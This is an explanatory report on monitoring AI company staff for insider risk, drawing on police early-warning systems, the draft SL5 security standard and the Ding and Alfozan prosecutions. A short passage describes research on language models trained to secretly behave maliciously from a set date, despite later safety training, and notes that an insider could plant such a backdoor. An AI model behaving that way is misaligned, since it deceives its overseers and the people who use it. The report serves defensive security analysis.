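# Monitoring AI company staff for insider risk: lessons from police early warning systems and personnel reliability programs

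## Insiders at AI companies and the programs meant to stop them

In security work, an insider is anyone with authorized access who could use it, knowingly or not, to cause harm. The term includes the great majority who will never misuse their access. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, a few thousand people can copy, alter or disable those systems, or decide whether they are safe to release. AI companies, governments and researchers have proposed vetting these people, watching them continuously and removing those who look risky.

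Such proposals assume that an employer can tell early enough which of its trusted staff will cause harm. Other employers have been trying to do this for decades. Police departments run computer systems that flag officers whose records suggest trouble, and organizations that handle nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens certify that staff are fit for the work and keep rechecking them. Their experience is useful because the general research is limited. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on applying personnel security to AI systems that act as insiders, says that many established personnel security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

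### Who has access

Much of an AI company's value lies in its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The engineers who train models and run them for customers handle weights directly. Researchers may never need a full copy, but they know the training methods and can change the data and code used to train the next model. Security staff control everyone else's permissions and often keep the logs that would reveal misuse, including their own. Executives know the company's plans and can order exceptions to its rules. Contractors, from data center technicians to people who label training data, may have some of the same access with looser ties to the company.

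Another group, made up of safety evaluators inside the company and testers from outside organizations, judges whether a model is dangerous. They can do damage without touching the weights, for instance by passing a model that should have failed or by leaking a method that makes it misbehave. Vetting them is awkward because a company that can remove an evaluator as a security risk could also use that power to remove one whose findings it dislikes.

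Besides job title, Martin and Mercer sort insiders by how deliberate their acts are, how far an outside party directs them, how well they hide, and when they became harmful. They report that most known insiders became harmful after joining rather than arriving with hostile intentions. If so, checks at hiring will miss most insiders, which is the main argument for continuous vetting, meaning repeated or automatic checks after an employer has granted access. However, the pattern comes from known cases, and trained infiltrators are presumably the insiders least likely to be discovered. Martin and Mercer also judge that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, could do the most harm.

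### Four kinds of harm

Theft is the taking of weights, code or designs for the insider's own use or someone else's. The Google case below is an example.

At an AI company, hidden tampering is a more worrying form of sabotage than open destruction. Martin and Mercer describe experiments in which researchers trained language models to secretly begin behaving maliciously on a certain date. Further training meant to make the models behave well did not fully remove the deception. An engineer with access to a training run could try the same thing on a real product, and the company might not find out until millions of people were using it.

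Unauthorized disclosure means passing information to people who have no right to it. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes charges that two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, gave Saudi officials nonpublic information about the site's users, including dissidents and critics of the Saudi government. A worker who tells a regulator about a dangerous practice also discloses company information, but the law protects some of these disclosures. A monitoring program built to catch unauthorized disclosures can easily catch reports to regulators too.

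An engineer can expose company secrets through carelessness, for example by copying code to a personal laptop to finish a job at the weekend and then having the laptop stolen. Whole companies can be careless too. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff told top leaders and the board, even before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, that the company's security was lax. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. These are former insiders' accounts of private conversations, but if they are accurate, better monitoring of individual staff would have addressed only part of the problem.

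### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room at its San Francisco offices. The device was in a USB port on the back of a television, hidden in toilet paper, according to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the charge as using or trying to use a device "to intercept oral communications". The charge does not cover stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

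Prosecutors allege more than the charge requires. The complaint describes camera footage of Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. It also says he asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and in early October that camera filmed him going in and checking behind the television. OpenAI had already found the device by then, although some later reports say this footage shows him planting it. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). A later motion, summarized in *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*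 (Focal News, 2026), refers to dozens of recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. The motion also describes his messages with a member of the Saudi royal family about AI projects in the kingdom.

No court has found any of this to be true. OpenAI said at the time of the arrest that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered him held as a flight risk, then on November 24 allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying at that hearing, which was about bail rather than guilt, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference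 Room* (2026), drawing on CNBC's reporting, says the defense claimed that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation was complete. The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was set for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

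### The Google trade-secrets case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has gone much further. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that trial evidence showed Ding moved more than two thousand pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own company. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

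A grand jury first indicted former Google engineer Ding on four counts of trade-secret theft, which the Department of Justice announced in March 2024 in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of both trade-secret theft and economic espionage (here, stealing to benefit the Chinese government). The judge threw out part of that verdict on August 20, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft conviction stand but found that evidence of an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft could not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing the remaining conviction, as MLex reported in October in *Former Google engineer Ding's company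 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's uploads went on for close to a year, and Alfozan, if the complaint against him is accurate, repeatedly returned to a room he had no legitimate reason to enter. A company watching the right records might have noticed either, but it would have been detecting the act itself or preparation for it. Police systems mostly rely on a pattern of earlier, milder misconduct by the same person. Catching someone in the act and predicting who will act are separate tasks, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. A company can also make the act harder for everybody. Researchers who spoke to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* drew that lesson from the Alfozan case and called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

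### Three kinds of program

An insider-threat program is a standing team that combines computer logs, personnel records and reports from colleagues to find risky insiders. The team might notice that an engineer who has just resigned is downloading far more than usual. Large companies and government agencies run such teams, and AI companies' security measures come closest to this model.

A personnel reliability program certifies people as fit for a dangerous job before they start it and keeps checking them afterward. Supervisors and medical staff look at factors such as drinking, debt, mental health and changes in behavior. Serious doubt about someone's fitness is enough to withdraw their certification and take them off the job, even if they have broken no rule.

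Police departments use an early intervention system (EIS), also called an early warning system, to flag officers whose records suggest trouble. Many departments use a threshold system, which flags anyone who reaches a set number of events in a set time, such as three complaints in a year. Some have tried a prediction model, which ranks officers by their estimated chance of a future event. A supervisor reviews the flagged officer's record and may offer counseling or retraining. In principle, the system is meant to help officers before discipline becomes necessary, and they usually stay at work in the meantime.

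A reliability program will remove some safe workers to keep an unsafe one away from a weapon. An EIS tolerates more risk because a department cannot sideline every officer who has had a bad year. Plans for AI companies borrow from both, and it matters a great deal to staff whether a flag leads to a conversation or the loss of a job.

### Counting right and wrong flags

In a hypothetical workforce of 1,000 people, 40 will commit misconduct in the coming year unless someone intervenes. A system flags 80 people.

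| | Would commit misconduct | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 912 | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that will do the thing being predicted, here 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The 48 flagged people who would have done nothing are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people the system flags, 48 in 960, or 5%. Recall is the share of future offenders it flags, 32 in 40, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged people who would have offended, 32 in 80, or 40%.

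Most of the people this system flags would be harmless, even though it catches four in five offenders and wrongly flags only one in twenty harmless people. At the same recall and false positive rate, precision falls as misconduct becomes rarer, which matters a great deal for something as uncommon as the theft of model weights.

Real programs cannot fill in the table with this much certainty. If a supervisor talks to a flagged officer and no misconduct is recorded over the next year, the talk may have worked or the flag may have been false, and the record looks the same either way. The bottom row is also uncertain, because it depends on someone discovering the misconduct.

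### What police systems can and cannot teach

Police officers resemble AI company staff in that their employer gives them unusual power, trusts them to use it largely unsupervised, and cannot take it away without stopping the work. A small share of officers also tends to account for a large share of complaints and uses of force, and picking out individuals makes most sense when problems are concentrated in this way. Police departments have used early warning systems for decades, long enough for researchers to evaluate some of them and for officers, supervisors and unions to adapt to them or evade them. AI companies have no comparable public record of monitoring their staff.

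Police early warning systems and insider-risk monitoring at AI companies differ most in the behavior they try to predict. Police misconduct is far more common than the theft of an AI model, so a department has many past cases to learn from. It is also more visible. A member of the public can complain about a rough arrest, and the officer may have to report the force used, whereas nobody outside the company sees an engineer copy a file. Finally, foreign states rarely plan police misconduct, but an engineer working for a foreign state may have been advised on what the employer monitors and may keep an exemplary record for years.

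Police results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how accurately a system could predict theft or sabotage at an AI company. AI companies could partly offset this because much of an engineer's work passes through machines that can log it, while a good deal of police work is recorded only in the officer's own account. But logs help more with detecting theft or sabotage under way than with predicting which of a thousand engineers will one day attempt it.

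## What AI companies do now and what has been proposed

AI companies already collect much of the data an insider-threat program would need. They publish far less about who reads it, what counts as suspicious and what happens to people who are flagged. Outside proposals are more specific. The most detailed, a draft standard from March 2026, would require something close to a government security clearance for private employees.

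### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025) describes what the company may collect about applicants and workers in the United States, including contractors. Depending on the role, Anthropic may confirm past jobs and qualifications before hiring someone, contact referees, search lists of sanctioned people and politically exposed persons (senior public officials and those close to them), and run a basic criminal records check. Once someone is hired, it may collect browsing and search history, access logs, uploads, downloads and camera footage. Anthropic also reserves the right, where the law permits, to monitor everything staff create, send, receive or store on company systems.

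A privacy notice like this describes the most a company may do. It doesn't cover how many people review the logs or what prompts them to look. The hiring checks are ordinary, much like those a bank would run. They don't include a credit report or questions about relatives or contacts abroad, although Anthropic may well do more for its most sensitive jobs than a notice to all staff describes.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, ahead of selling shares to the public. In the filing, the company warns of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and states that such people have already targeted it, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Companies about to sell shares have a legal motive to list every risk they can think of, and the warning includes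 no numbers. Still, a statement that something has happened is stronger evidence than the usual warning that it might. Anthropic adds that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, which identity checks at hiring do not address.

Most of what the public knows about security inside the companies' offices comes from a Financial Times investigation, summarized by Constantin, that relied on people familiar with the companies' plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency, Paul Nakasone, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence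 agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. At Meta, staff from elsewhere in the company cannot enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, but they mostly learned it in agencies whose staff accept clearances, and often polygraph tests, as a condition of the job. AI engineers have not agreed to such conditions. Divided offices are easier to justify because the restrictions apply to everybody and don't require the company to judge who is likely to betray it. Someone does have to enforce the restrictions, though. The engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, for example, allegedly kept returning to a room he had no authority to use.

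The indictment of Linwei Ding gives a better view of Google's staff monitoring than company policy does. It describes a system that logged certain data transfers to and from Google's network, and alleges that Ding evaded it by pasting material into a notes application and saving the notes as PDF files before uploading them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is one of twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR. Such policies set out what protections a model needs as it becomes more dangerous, and employee monitoring is at most a small part of them.

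### Insiders in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic has changed at least twice how its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) treats insiders. The policy is a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It sorted those safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, included a security standard for protecting model weights. Until May 2025, the only insider threat that standard excluded was "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this in its changelog as a minor revision to a footnote.

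About a week later, the company applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the amended policy counted people with access to systems that process model weights as sophisticated insiders. If so, the standard no longer promised protection against many of the employees best placed to steal the weights. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the charge that Anthropic weakened its insider protections without openly acknowledging it. That is partly unfair, since Anthropic did list the change in its public changelog, but it described the change as "minor," so few readers would have realized how many people it might concern.

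Anthropic may have kept the same monitoring in place after the amendment, and the change can be read as an honest admission that the company could not promise to stop a determined engineer. But outsiders relying on the policy could no longer assume that ASL-3 covered that threat.

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that ASL-3 protections still apply across the company's models and that security must once again cover insider threats. On his reading, the most demanding language is advice to the whole industry, which the policy says should protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive and aim for SL4, a security level from the research institute RAND. Mowshowitz welcomed this recommendation but saw nothing in the framework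 that would make Anthropic follow it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8, also separates recommendations for the industry from the company's own roadmap.

### The draft Security Level 5 standard

RAND's scale comes from its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. It runs from SL1, which keeps out amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. SL3 is the first level that includes protection against insiders. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

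*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what the top level, SL5, would require. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to $1 billion. Security chiefs and engineers from the leading companies contributed, but according to the acknowledgments, this does not mean they endorse the result. The document is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) and is not binding.

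Under the draft, a company assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenLs), based on how much access it gives to protected models and the infrastructure that secures them. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of model weights, who work in separate compartments. The company reviews these ratings every year and whenever a job changes substantially.

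| Level | Screening | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background form; repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality; acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Background form; repeated at intervals | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Background form; repeated at intervals | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and references | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges that some actions need two people |
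| SenL-5 | As SenL-4; repeated every 13 months | Also follows custodian rules and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The background form is a "Private SF-86". The government's SF-86 is the long questionnaire for security clearance applicants, covering past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental health history. The private version would ask for comparable disclosures, and the company would check them using only sources that a private employer can lawfully consult. This check would be much weaker than the government's, because federal investigators can compare answers with law enforcement and intelligence records, and lying to them is a crime. A company that catches a lie can generally do little more than dismiss the person.

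Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest approximation of a government clearance that private companies can feasibly achieve, but they say it is an open question whether private vetting can ever be enough against the opponent they describe. They also don't settle how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, or whether companies can carry out the monitoring in states with strict privacy laws.

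The form would go to everyone, including people at SenL-1. This is surprising because the form is modeled on the SF-86, which the government reserves for national security positions. Even a recruiter or an accountant with no access to a protected model would have to fill it out. The company would then hold sensitive personal histories on its entire workforce, which would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

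Repeat screening, by contrast, barely increases with access. Over six years, someone at SenL-1 would have four scheduled rescreenings and someone at SenL-5 would have five. Ding's uploads from Google went on for about eleven months, so a thief working at the same pace could begin and finish between two screenings thirteen months apart. The draft also calls for an extra screening when someone moves to a higher level or when monitoring turns up something worrying, and the second trigger matters more than the scheduled rescreenings.

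The levels differ most in monitoring. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, monitoring means periodic criminal checks and account audits. By SenL-5, the company intensively monitors what a custodian does on the restricted systems. A team from information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and human resources combines the information, and when risk indicators emerge it can act to protect the company, including by suspending access. The draft leaves the monitoring techniques, the thresholds for action and the criteria for judging someone's background to a separate framework document, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people the scheme would flag in a year.

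### From new hire to weight custodian

Suppose an engineer named Marta, whose parents live in Brazil, joins an AI company to build billing software. Her job is rated SenL-1. She completes the background form, signs a confidentiality agreement and acknowledges that the company will monitor her accounts. If the company needs her to start before the checks are complete, it can give her provisional access with extra controls. At this stage she can do roughly what an engineer at any software company can.

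Two years later she moves to a team that prepares code for training new models, work the company rates SenL-3. The move triggers a new screening, and she must now report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work. The company has not yet written or adopted rules on whether a weekly call to her mother is a reportable contact. If it is, these calls will fill most of her reports, and reviewers will have to spot the one unusual name among dozens of routine entries.

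Under the draft, a company interviews SenL-4 employees, such as those who keep its strongest model running, and people who know them about their character and reliability. These employees also tell the company when they travel. They can enter the protected areas that hold the most sensitive systems only if a SenL-5 employee escorts them and logs what they do.

In her sixth year she becomes a weight custodian. The company rescreens her every 13 months and closely monitors her work on the restricted systems. She cannot copy the weights alone, because sensitive operations on them require a second authorized person. She has also accepted restrictions that will still apply in her next job.

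That winter Marta gets divorced, takes on debt and flies home for a funeral without telling the company first. If the insider-threat team treats debt and unreported travel as indicators, the draft would give it good grounds to suspend her access while it asks questions. She would almost certainly turn out to be harmless. A custodian recruited by a foreign service would have reported the trip well in advance and given a sensible reason for it. The company might still be right to pause Marta's access for a few days, given what she can reach, but it would learn little about her loyalty by doing so.

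### RAND's work and the field-wide agenda

*Securing AI Model Weights* took a broader approach than the SenL scheme. In addition to insider-threat programs, RAND recommended keeping weights on a small number of controlled systems and reducing how many people can reach them. Both measures make vetting easier, since a company can know thirty weight custodians well but not a thousand.

Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights. A later report from RAND extends the same security levels to algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build a better model. These insights are held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and they can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor sees. RAND argues that companies can still reduce the risk substantially, and that many may already take the steps it recommends at the lower levels. But a company that concentrates its closest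 scrutiny on weight custodians will watch researchers less closely, and any of them could explain a training method over dinner, where no log would record it. This is probably the best argument for the turnstiles and separate buildings, which limit who learns the method.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do next, drawing on a workshop and more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. Its priority areas include personnel vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities, grouped with other work that companies and governments need to do together, but vetting is not among the ten most important areas. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranks second. This could help with false identities, because an applicant exposed by one lab can otherwise try the next lab under another name.

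The endorsements of vetting in the RAND report, the agenda and the SL5 draft are not independent. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both the RAND report and the agenda. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments include Gil Gekker, who led the agenda, and two of his coauthors. Some overlap is unavoidable in a field as small as security. The agenda's rankings also measure what experts consider important, not whether vetting picks out the right people.

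### What governments ask and offer

The US government has offered to help AI companies vet their staff, but it has also shown that it might restrict foreign access to models instead. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. About a week later, on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on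 June 30.

Companies with many foreign researchers have a strong reason to want credible vetting, because without it those researchers may be excluded for their nationality. Just Security recommends that they borrow from defense contractors and chip makers, which have long used written plans to control foreign employees' access to restricted technology. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons-related knowledge would face a review of their travel, contacts and financial ties abroad. The few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and be vetted continuously. This is a lighter and more sensible starting point than asking everyone to fill out a background form.

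Government help would fill the largest gap in the private scheme. An agency could check a name against classified records and give the company a recommendation without disclosing the evidence, which would also ease some of the difficulties that California's hiring law creates. But an employee who lost their job because of the recommendation would find it very hard to contest, since neither they nor the employer could see the file it was based on.

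European rules are less demanding. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, calls for companies to include insiders among the threats their security addresses. It lists measures such as training staff to recognize and report insider threats, and background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights or the systems that control that access. Like RAND's first report, the code bases its checks on access to weights, and it lets companies decide how thorough the checks should be.

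### Warning signs and the evidence for them

Some approaches go beyond a person's record and try to assess character and circumstances. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers described an influential one in 2015, which they called the critical path. In their model, certain people start with a predisposition, such as poor social skills or a history of breaking rules, and then come under stress from money, family or work. The person begins to behave in worrying ways, and the employer ignores the signs or handles them badly. An employer using this model would look for difficult personalities at hiring and for debt, divorce and disputes at work later. The government's clearance guidelines consider similar factors, and Just Security suggests adapting them for the most sensitive AI jobs to weigh factors including foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

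The case for watching such signs comes mainly from looking back at people who did harm. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft, cites "compelling evidence" that behavior such as lasting disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues often comes before some types of insider crime. Even if that is true, such behavior may be of little use for identifying who will commit a crime. Suppose a company of 1,000 has 100 employees in debt, and one of them will later steal from it. Flagging everyone in debt would catch the future thief, but 99 of the 100 people flagged would be innocent. To judge an indicator, a company has to know how common it is among staff who never steal.

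The difficulty is clearest with foreign ties. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. At a company with a similar mix, a rule that flagged every continuing contact abroad could flag most of the research staff. A narrower test, which Just Security takes from arms-export rules, would flag fewer people. It looks for regular travel to particular countries, contact with their agents or nationals, and continuing business or financial ties there. Just Security supports the test by citing decades of use in other industries, which shows that it is workable but not that it catches spies.

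The SL5 draft has the same weakness. Its thirty references include specifications for shielded rooms, network encryption and secure chips, but no study testing whether a background form, an interview or a report of foreign travel predicts theft or sabotage. For the personnel measures, it mainly cites the task force's own framework. A company might reasonably adopt some of these measures anyway, since a stolen model cannot be recovered and several of the checks are cheap. But it would be relying on professional judgment, without knowing how many harmless people to expect the measures to flag for each dangerous one.

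## How police systems flag officers, and how often the flags are wrong

Police records give some idea of how many harmless people a monitoring system flags for each one who goes on to do wrong. Researchers have taken flags from several departments, or generated new ones from old records, and checked what the flagged officers did next. Most of the flags for serious misconduct were wrong. Prediction models were more accurate than thresholds, but not accurate enough to support conclusions about a particular officer.

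By 2016, about 69% of US police departments with at least 100 officers had an early warning system, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Early Intervention Systems* (2021). Systems that flag officers using thresholds are still more common than those that use prediction models.

### What the systems count

An early intervention system (EIS) uses events that a department already records. *Early Intervention Systems* (Russek and Fitzpatrick, 2021) lists the usual inputs in eight US cities. All eight count uses of force, and most count shootings, complaints from the public, disciplinary actions and lawsuits. Half count vehicle pursuits and crashes.

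Few of these events are misconduct in themselves. Officers may use force lawfully or have good reason to chase a car, and a city may settle a weak lawsuit because fighting it would cost more. Departments count these events anyway because the first signs of trouble may be things they cannot punish, such as a complaint that investigators could not prove. *Police Early Intervention Systems* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2018) gives this as one reason to have an EIS.

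### How a count becomes a flag

The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department in North Carolina built a typical threshold system in 2005. Police Chief Magazine's *Building Better Early Intervention Systems* (2016) lists its limits: two accidents, two injuries or two pursuits in 180 days, three complaints in 180 days, three uses of force in 90 days, or any five of these events in 180 days. The department's leaders chose the numbers by judgment. Such a system is cheap and easy to explain, but officers who know the limits can try to stay under them.

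Some departments use ratios instead. Los Angeles, for example, has compared an officer's number of uses of force with their number of arrests. Others compare officers with peers in similar jobs, as Pittsburgh was the first to do. Such a system commonly flags anyone more than two standard deviations above the peer average. The standard deviation measures how widely people in the group differ. If patrol officers on one shift average two complaints with a standard deviation of one, the system flags an officer who has more than four.

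To build a prediction model, researchers give a computer program the records of many officers up to some date, along with what each officer did afterward, and the program finds which combinations of earlier events tended to come before misconduct. The model then scores and ranks current officers. Because it considers these events together, it can flag an officer who falls just short of every threshold. It can also treat four complaints in one month differently from four spread over five years. The department still has to decide how far down the ranking to flag officers, which depends on how many it can help and how many wrong flags it will tolerate.

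### The officer on the night shift

Suppose two officers are equally careful, and each uses force in one arrest out of 20. One works nights in a high-crime area and makes 24 arrests in 90 days. The other works mornings in a business district and makes four. Under a rule that flags three uses of force in 90 days, the night officer has about a 12% chance of a flag and the morning officer about a 0.05% chance. Over four such periods, the chance of at least one flag is 39% for the night officer and 0.2% for the morning officer, so the night officer's risk is roughly 200 times as high with only six times as many arrests.

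Carton, Helsby and colleagues (2016) point out in *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* that Charlotte's old system applied the same thresholds to a midnight shift in a high-crime area and a morning shift in the business district. Dividing uses of force by arrests would put both officers in the example at one in 20. But the morning officer makes so few arrests that a single use of force in 90 days would push the ratio to one in four, so a ratio is unreliable for anyone who does little of the activity in the denominator. Comparing the night officer with other night officers is fairer if the peer groups are well chosen. Worden and colleagues warn that choosing them is difficult because risks vary between beats in the same district and between shifts. Comparison with a peer average also hides any bad habit that the whole group shares.

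At an AI company, the equivalent of the police night shift is a job that requires unusual access. A rule that flags large transfers of model weights will mostly flag the engineers whose job is to transfer them. Engineers on call for outages log in at three in the morning, and evaluators who test whether a model would help someone build a weapon have to type requests that would be alarming from anyone else.

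Peer comparison works less well at an AI company than in a police department, because the company may have only three or four people doing a given sensitive job. Exempting them would be worse, since they could do the most damage. Checking each unusual action against a stated reason is more promising. If a transfer has a matching work order, it passes, and if it doesn't, the company asks about it. This takes more effort than counting, but the company doesn't need to know what is normal for a job that hardly anyone does.

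### What 100 flags contain

The University of Chicago Crime Lab, a research center that has helped build these systems, compared a threshold system with a prediction model using records from a large US department. Russek and Fitzpatrick report how many adverse events occurred within two years among the 1% of officers each method ranked as riskiest. They counted suspensions, sustained complaints, and off-duty complaints about domestic incidents or substance use. Investigators sustain a complaint when they conclude that the event happened and broke the rules. There were 11 adverse events per 100 officers across the department, 29 per 100 officers flagged by the threshold system, and 50 per 100 flagged by the model.

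These figures count adverse events, and one officer can have several. The model's 50 events therefore involved at most 50 of the 100 officers it flagged, so at least 50 had no adverse event in the two years. The same was true of at least 71 of the 100 flagged by thresholds. The model is the better way to choose officers for counseling if a department can offer it to only 100 people. But if the department punished everyone the model flagged, at least half of those punished would have had no further adverse event in that period.

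The model looks weaker when it predicts only one kind of event. The table applies the Crime Lab's rates to a department of 10,000 officers that flags the riskiest 1%, or 100 officers, separately for each kind of complaint.

| Complaint within two years | Officers who would receive one | Correct flags out of 100 | Share of those officers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any complaint from the public | 3,010 | 69 | 2% |
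| Excessive force with physical contact | 50 | 2 | 8% |
| Complaint leading to suspension | 50 | 2 | 3% |
| Domestic violence | 20 | 2 | 9% |

The published rates for excessive force are not quite consistent with each other, because two correct flags would be 4% of 50 officers, not 8%. Rounding cannot explain the whole gap. The other rows are consistent.

Of 100 officers flagged as at risk of a domestic violence complaint, two would receive one and 98 would not. About 18 unflagged officers would also receive one. The model is still about nine times better than picking names at random, because a random 100 would include an average of 0.2 such officers. When an event is rare, a model can do much better than chance and still be wrong about almost everyone it flags. The 69 correct flags for complaints of any kind are less impressive than they seem, because 30 of any 100 officers picked at random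 would receive one.

A department could catch more of the 20 by flagging more officers, but the added officers would have lower scores, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong. If only 2% of flags are correct, it would be reasonable to offer all 100 flagged officers a confidential talk with a counselor, but very hard to defend taking them off patrol.

### Charlotte

The Charlotte-Mecklenburg department gave researchers nearly all its records, with names removed. The records went back to the early 2000s and included 14 million dispatches, 1.6 million traffic stops, 350,000 arrests and 20,000 internal affairs records. Carton and colleagues turned them into 432 measurements of each officer's history, work and surroundings, such as recent arrests, training hours, calls involving suicide, and conditions in the neighborhoods the officer patrolled. Their best model was a random forest, which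 combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts officers by a series of yes-or-no questions about their records.

The team tested the model by using data available at the end of 2009 to predict 2010, then moving forward a year and repeating the process, so that the model never had information from the year it was predicting.

The old thresholds flagged 667 officers, of whom 43 had an adverse event within a year and 624 did not. The model flagged 475, of whom 48 had an event and 427 did not. It wrongly flagged 197 fewer officers and caught 58% of those who had an event, compared with 52% for the thresholds. The share of flags that were correct rose from about 6% to 10%, so about nine in ten of the model's flags were still wrong.

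In the raw counts, the old threshold system flagged 44% of the officers in the comparison, and 6.4% of those it flagged had an adverse event. Choosing officers at random would have been right about 5.5% of the time, the rate among all officers in the comparison. Chicago Booth Review's *Machine learning can improve police departments' early-intervention systems* (2021) describes the old system as only slightly better than chance at telling high-risk officers from low-risk ones.

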